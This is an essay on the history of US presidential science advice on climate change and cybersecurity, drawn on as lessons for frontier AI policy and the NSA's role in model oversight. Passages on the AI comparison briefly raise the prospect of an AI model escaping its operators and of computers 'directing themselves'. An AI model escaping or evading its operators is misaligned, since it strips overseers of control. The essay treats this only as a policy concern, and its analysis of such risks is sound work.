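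Congress had ordered one more Academy study in a 1980 law that promoted synthetic fuels. The physicist William Nierenberg chaired the committee, which published *Changing Climate* in 1983. The report's chapters on physical science largely agreed with earlier work. But Schelling and William Nordhaus, another economist, thought the harm was distant and uncertain and people could adapt to much of it. Overall, the committee advised continuing to study the problem and not yet moving away from fossil fuels.

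Historians disagree about how the committee reached this position. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argue that Nierenberg played down the danger. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, present the report as a consensus of its authors. Nicolas Nierenberg, the paper's first author, is the chairman's son. On either account, the estimate of warming had hardly changed, so the more relaxed message came from judgements about cost and adaptation. Loetscher writes that the administration then used the report to justify delay, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had published a report expressing more concern that autumn.

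Public concern grew after the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun. Congress responded with the Global Change Research Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990. Climate research had long been divided among agencies with separate budgets (Weart 2018, *Government*), and the law addressed this by requiring a joint research plan. It also gave the White House science office a part in coordinating the plan and called for a scientific assessment at least every four years, but it did not limit emissions.

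### Where the advice failed

The advisers' evidence on temperature was fairly weak in 1965 but strong by 1979, when every model the National Academy of Sciences examined predicted more than negligible warming.

The offices made definite recommendations about research and had some success with them. Congress passed two research laws, and the 1990 one is still in force, although the Trump administration dismissed the contributors to the next national assessment in April 2025. The offices did much worse on emissions, and the failure began with their recommendations. PSAC and Press did not propose a limit, so no president had to accept or reject one from his science adviser.

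A bolder recommendation would probably have failed as well. The environmental council's limit was not adopted, but its timing was so bad that its failure is weak evidence. In 1979 Carter wanted more domestic fuel, and a science adviser who opposed synthetic fuels would have been arguing against the president's main energy programme. Press might still have had some effect with a smaller request, such as requiring officials to count a synthetic fuel plant's emissions before it could receive federal money.

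The cost to powerful industries partly explains the inaction. Fossil fuels supplied about nine-tenths of American energy, so limits would have affected almost every business and household. But the industry's organised campaign against climate policy came mostly later, and its best-known lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, formed in 1989. In 1977, Schlesinger knew without pressure from oil companies that Carter had other priorities.

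The slow pace of the harm probably mattered more in those early years. William Elliott, a government climate scientist in the 1970s, doubted that anyone would accept a lower standard of living "because people will be a few degrees warmer in 50 years". The American Institute of Physics' *Initial Conditions Episode 3 Climate Change Science in the 1970s* quotes him as adding that no politician would support harsh measures without alternative fuels. A president who limited coal in 1979 would have lost political support at once, while most of the benefit would have gone to people not yet born.

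By 1979, uncertainty was a respectable but poor reason for officials to wait. Even 1.5°C, the bottom of Charney's range, was a large change for the whole planet, and the top was 4.5°C. A government that wanted a much narrower range before acting would have had to wait until about 2021. Press was right to ask for research, which could still help in other ways, such as making solar power cheaper, but it was a mistake to treat research as a substitute for a decision about fuel.

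### How far the comparison with AI holds

Commercial pressure is at least as strong with frontier AI as it was with climate change, and the companies are closer to the advisers. The heads of several large AI companies now sit on PCAST, whereas Exxon's managers, who heard about global warming from their own scientist, did not sit on PSAC. The fear of falling behind China also has much the same effect as Carter's fear of depending on foreign oil, because it makes any limit seem to help a rival.

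Some AI safety measures would be far cheaper than cutting emissions. Cutting emissions meant replacing power stations, furnaces and cars across the country, while independent testing would apply to a handful of developers. Stopping the training of larger models would cost those companies much more than testing, so the comparison with fossil fuels applies better to a pause.

Slow harm is the explanation that applies least to AI. Carbon dioxide built up over generations, but Mythos led to an executive order within about two months. This speed helps AI advisers get a president's attention but leaves them less time to correct a mistake. Press could reasonably propose several years of research, but an AI adviser who did the same might end up studying models that nobody used any more.

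Officials can use uncertainty to justify waiting on both climate change and AI, and the present dispute over how much evidence AI policy needs repeats some of the arguments of 1977. But the uncertainty about losing control of AI is deeper. Charney's group knew the basic physics and could give a numerical estimate with an error range. Nobody has a comparable formula for how likely a model with a given amount of computing power is to escape its operators. An AI adviser therefore can't honestly promise the kind of estimate climate scientists had by 1979, and a president who demands one before acting may wait indefinitely.

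Evidence is also harder to get for AI than it was for climate change. Keeling published his measurements, and any government could check them with its own instruments, which is not true of AI companies' internal tests. Calling for more research was a weak response to climate change after the Charney report, but a rule requiring AI companies to produce and share evidence would be a real change.

Presidential science advisers have partly kept the habit of recommending only research when they advise on AI. PCAST's 2024 report on AI mostly recommended more resources for scientists. The council's study of AI risk will be a better comparison with Press's memorandum, because the study concerns the danger itself.

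AI may be easier for one country to control than greenhouse gas emissions. Every country burns fossil fuels, so American limits alone could not have stopped global warming. The U.S. government can regulate most of the leading AI developers directly, although that advantage shrinks as foreign models catch up.

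## Cybersecurity, 1970 to 2024

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for frontier AI. Companies developed the technology quickly, attackers adapted to each defence, and companies and intelligence agencies held much of the knowledge. Government advisers described the main weaknesses of computer networks as early as 1970. Officials acted on some of the advice, usually late and sometimes only after a serious attack, and security bodies gained most of the authority.

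### The Ware report

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that many people had to share one, each working at a separate terminal. The Pentagon worried that someone without a clearance might be able to read secret files on the same machine. In 1967 its research agency, now called DARPA, formed a task force under the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's council of outside advisers. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, chaired it. The members came from the NSA, the CIA, universities and companies such as IBM. Only one of about two dozen worked in the Executive Office of the President, although Nixon still had a science office there.

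*Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a 1970 report by a Defense Science Board task force, concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, where cleared staff used guarded terminals, but not an open one, where uncleared people connected from unguarded places. The internet later became an open system with billions of users.

Ware's group wanted the Pentagon to write interim standards and to lift its ban on shared computers so that people could gain experience with them. It also saw an "immediate" need for a body to certify that systems were secure, and suggested the NSA. The Pentagon issued a policy for shared computers in December 1972, but did not set up a computer security centre at the NSA until 1981. The centre published its criteria for rating the security of systems in 1983.

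The task force classified *Security Controls for Computer Systems* because readers might mistake it for official policy, even though a good technical library held the same information. When RAND reissued the report, Ware (1979) explained that civilian agencies and most of industry had generally been unable to get a copy. DARPA declassified it in 1975.

### The 2005 request for $90 million

In March 2004 OSTP asked the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), a council of computing experts that Congress had created, to examine federal research on cybersecurity. PITAC published its report, *Cyber Security: A Crisis of Prioritization*, in February 2005.

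PITAC argued that the internet's designers had trusted its few early users, and that companies were now endlessly patching the result. Most defences protected the edge of a network, so an intruder who got past them could go almost anywhere. In the first half of 2004, attackers took an average of 5.8 days to develop a working attack on a newly public flaw, down from months in earlier years. The committee wanted research into "mutual suspicion", in which every part of a network keeps checking every other part. The federal government did not require its agencies to plan for a similar approach, called zero trust, until 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into several of them.

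PITAC made four main recommendations. OSTP's director, John Marburger, gave the administration's response to Congress that May, in *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S* (Marburger, 2005):

| Recommendation | Response by May 2005 |
|---|---|
| Give the National Science Foundation $90 million more a year for basic civilian research | The 2006 budget request had $70 million for its cybersecurity research, up from $57 million in 2004 |
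| Double the number of civilian researchers by 2010, from a base of fewer than 250 specialists at universities | No target; the foundation was starting a research centre led by Berkeley |
| Turn research into products faster | OSTP was still evaluating the advice |
| Have one interagency group coordinate the research | OSTP was already carrying this out |

The increase for the National Science Foundation was about a seventh of what PITAC wanted, and the White House had sent Congress that budget before the report came out. The Department of Homeland Security did not make up the difference. That October, PITAC's former co-chair Ed Lazowska said the department spent roughly $17 million of its $1.3 billion science budget on cybersecurity, according to Horning (2005).

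OSTP accepted the advice that cost almost nothing. Lazowska later said that OSTP had given the committee "strict instructions" not to recommend more money, and that the committee's request met with "cold stares" (Nextgov, *IT group missing just one thing*, 2006). If he was right, OSTP had tried to prevent the committee's most definite recommendation.

The other dispute was over secrecy. PITAC found that DARPA was moving towards short-term and classified work, but the government could tell the committee only that the agency spent between $40 million and $150 million a year on cybersecurity research. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) reported that DARPA's funding for university-led computing research of all kinds fell from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004.

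DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, defended classification at the hearing where Marburger testified. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, his agency had strengthened Slammer, a worm that had spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and released it on a test network of several hundred computers. The worm wrecked the network in seconds, but a new defence stopped it. Tether wanted to keep the defence secret until attackers could no longer design around it. Tom Leighton, who had led PITAC's study, replied that a secret defence would not protect the public. William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, added that stopping one worm left perhaps half a million other bugs in Windows.

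### Why the committee lapsed

President Bush let PITAC's charter expire on 1 June 2005, three months after the report. The committee had been about to review all federal computing research.

The Computing Research Association, which represents university computer scientists, suspected that officials feared this review. Its *PITAC Allowed to Expire* (2005) suggested that the committee might have asked for more money when the budget was tight. Harris Miller, who led a trade association, also thought the administration disliked hearing about its shortcomings. Others guessed that officials were choosing new members. Nextgov's *President pulls the plug on PITAC* (2005) reported that OSTP would not discuss the decision but called the committee valuable.

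In September Bush gave PITAC's duties to PCAST. PCAST's co-chair, the venture capitalist Floyd Kvamme, said this raised the subject "to a new level", and some former PITAC members agreed (Nextgov, *PITAC gets new life as part of PCAST*, 2005). Miller thought PCAST already had too much to do. When PCAST took up the subject in January 2006, it had no new members and discussed computing research for 40 minutes. It published the broad review in August 2007.

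The timing makes retaliation plausible, but neglect explains more of the record. Bush had also left PITAC without members from December 2001 until mid-2003, as CRA noted, before his own appointees could have displeased him. The White House would probably not have let the committee lapse twice if it had badly wanted advice on computing.

### PCAST's advice to Obama

PCAST gave President Obama a report on cybersecurity in February 2013 and released an unclassified version that November (SC Magazine, *Advisory group to Obama ISPs should step up real time threat response*). Craig Mundie of Microsoft and the physicist William Press led the work. The first finding of PCAST's *Immediate Opportunities for Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2013) was that the government "rarely follows accepted best practices" (Gallagher, 2013, *President's tech council plays sad trombone for federal cyber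 security*).

Paul Strassmann, a former Pentagon technology chief, called the PCAST report "neither actionable nor immediate". In *Presidents Technology Council Says* (Strassmann, 2013), he objected to relying on internet providers for defence because they compete with one another and have a limited role. His verdict was too harsh, since PCAST had told agencies to stop using outdated operating systems such as Windows XP within two years. That advice was sound because Microsoft was about to stop issuing free security fixes for XP, although the company also stood to sell many of the replacements. In June 2015 the Navy was still paying Microsoft for special support.

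That same month, the government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management. They had taken data on about 21.5 million people. The White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to fix basic weaknesses, and the share of civilian staff who logged in with strong authentication, such as a smart card, rose from 42 to 72 per cent. The theft led agencies to improve their security practices more in a few weeks than PCAST's advice had in two years.

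PCAST also wanted companies and the government to share information about attacks in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Presidential Advisory Board*. In December 2015 Congress gave legal protection to companies that did so, but it had been debating such bills since 2011. The protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025.

### The 2024 report on physical systems

By 2024 attackers could use computers to interfere with water, electricity and hospitals. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) assumed that some attacks would succeed and examined how essential services could keep running. A water company, for example, might set a minimum supply to maintain while its computers are down.

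Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Phil Venables of Google led the working group. A PCAST briefing also lists Lisa Su, who sits on Trump's council too, and Dan Geer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA helped create. The group wanted CISA to help set performance goals, according to the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024). It also recommended strengthening the agencies responsible for each industry and holding chief executives and boards accountable (Industrial Cyber's *PCAST report urges strengthening of nation's cyber-physical systems, focused on building resiliency*).

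Two months later, in April 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum that told agencies to set minimum security requirements for critical infrastructure. It matched some of PCAST's aims, but officials had started work on it before the report. The clearest response to PCAST was a smaller step in September 2024, when the federal office that coordinates computing research asked the public for ideas for the national research plan PCAST had recommended (NITRD, 2024). Biden left office less than four months later, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the April memorandum.

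### How security bodies took over

The White House gained a separate cybersecurity office in 2001, when Richard Clarke moved there from his job as counter-terrorism chief (Government Executive, *Ex-cybersecurity czar blasts Bush's efforts*, 2004). He left in 2003, and much of the work went to the new Department of Homeland Security. Clarke complained that neither the department nor the budget office had a senior enough official working only on cybersecurity. A budget official replied that the administration had "thoroughly vetted" the issue (Government Executive, *Former, current Bush officials battle on cybersecurity*, 2003).

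This left responsibility unclear. In 2005, Jim Lewis of the think tank CSIS counted about a dozen committees that claimed a role and concluded that "no one's in charge" (Information Security News). The overlap continued in 2013, when a separate infrastructure council approved its own cybersecurity report the same day PCAST discussed another (NIAC (2013)).

Operational power became more concentrated. The Pentagon created Cyber Command in 2009 under the NSA's director. A 2014 law let Homeland Security issue binding orders to civilian agencies, and Congress turned the department's cyber division into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018. White House coordination was less stable. Obama appointed a cybersecurity coordinator on the National Security Council staff in 2009, and Trump's national security adviser abolished the post in 2018.

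Congress then created a post that a president could not abolish alone. On 1 January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill that established the Office of the National Cyber Director. That June the Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA.

The new office resembles OSTP in some ways, since its director needs Senate confirmation, advises the president and reviews agencies' budgets without controlling them. A law made the office permanent but gave it little power to issue orders, which helps explain why the director had a large part in drafting the June 2026 AI order but was given a mostly consultative role in it.

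The four questions about influence give mixed answers:

| Report | Had the evidence? | Definite advice? | Who acted? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Yes, through members from the NSA, the CIA and industry | Yes | The Pentagon in 1972, and its centre at the NSA from 1981 | The rating criteria lasted about two decades |
| 2005 | Mostly; DARPA's spending was unclear | Yes, down to the dollar | OSTP on coordination; nobody provided the full $90 million | The coordination outlived the committee |
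| 2013 | Yes | Partly | Homeland Security and the budget office, mainly in 2015 | Homeland Security kept its power to issue orders |
| 2024 | Yes | Partly | The research office asked for comments | Doubtful after the change of president |

The 1970 report did best, probably because it advised the department that owned the computers. The Pentagon could change its own rules, whereas PITAC needed money from the White House and Congress.

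### Is AI following the same path?

AI policy has broadly followed the same path as cybersecurity policy, but much faster. The government took half a century to get from the Ware report to the National Cyber Director. It took less than three years to get from President Biden's AI order, which had companies report to the Commerce Department, to President Trump's, which put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to cover. In both fields, incidents moved officials more than reports did.

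Outsiders have less evidence to study on AI, however. Anyone with an infected computer could study the Slammer worm, and Leighton knew the internet's weaknesses from running a company that carried much of its traffic. A university scientist can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees.

The case for security agencies rests on their skill, secrecy and power. The NSA's hackers can judge how well a model breaks into computers, and Tether's argument for keeping the worm defence secret also applies to the classified AI benchmark. Security agencies can often act on the problems they find. CISA can order civilian agencies to repair a flaw, whereas PCAST could only report that they had not repaired it.

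The main objections also come from the history of cybersecurity. Classification kept the Ware report from most of the companies whose machines needed protection. An agency that both attacks and defends computer networks also has divided interests. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. By then someone had stolen the NSA's method. In May 2017, attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the patch. An agency that found that an AI model was unusually good at breaking into foreign networks might likewise prefer to use that ability secretly.

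Security agencies may also neglect dangers outside their mission. PITAC found that they favoured short-term work for their own needs over basic research that everyone could use. They could neglect research on loss of control in the same way, because the companies that train the models need the results. At the 2005 hearing, Congressman Brad Sherman asked for research into keeping very capable computers from becoming self-aware and directing themselves, which he compared to designing brakes for a car. He put the question to Tether, DARPA's director, although the president's science adviser was also testifying. Tether called the idea "a little counterculture" but promised to try to have somebody do it.

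Congress has divided this kind of work between civilian and military agencies before. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including some civilian ones. Many members of Congress did not want a military agency overseeing civilian information, so the Computer Security Act of 1987 made the agency now called NIST responsible for setting standards for unclassified civilian systems, with the NSA as a technical adviser.

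A similar law for AI could leave secret tests of hacking ability with the NSA and require NIST's AI testing centre to study loss of control and publish what it safely can. To do this well, the centre would need a much larger budget and enough independence to publish results that the White House dislikes. The 1987 law did not guarantee NIST that independence.
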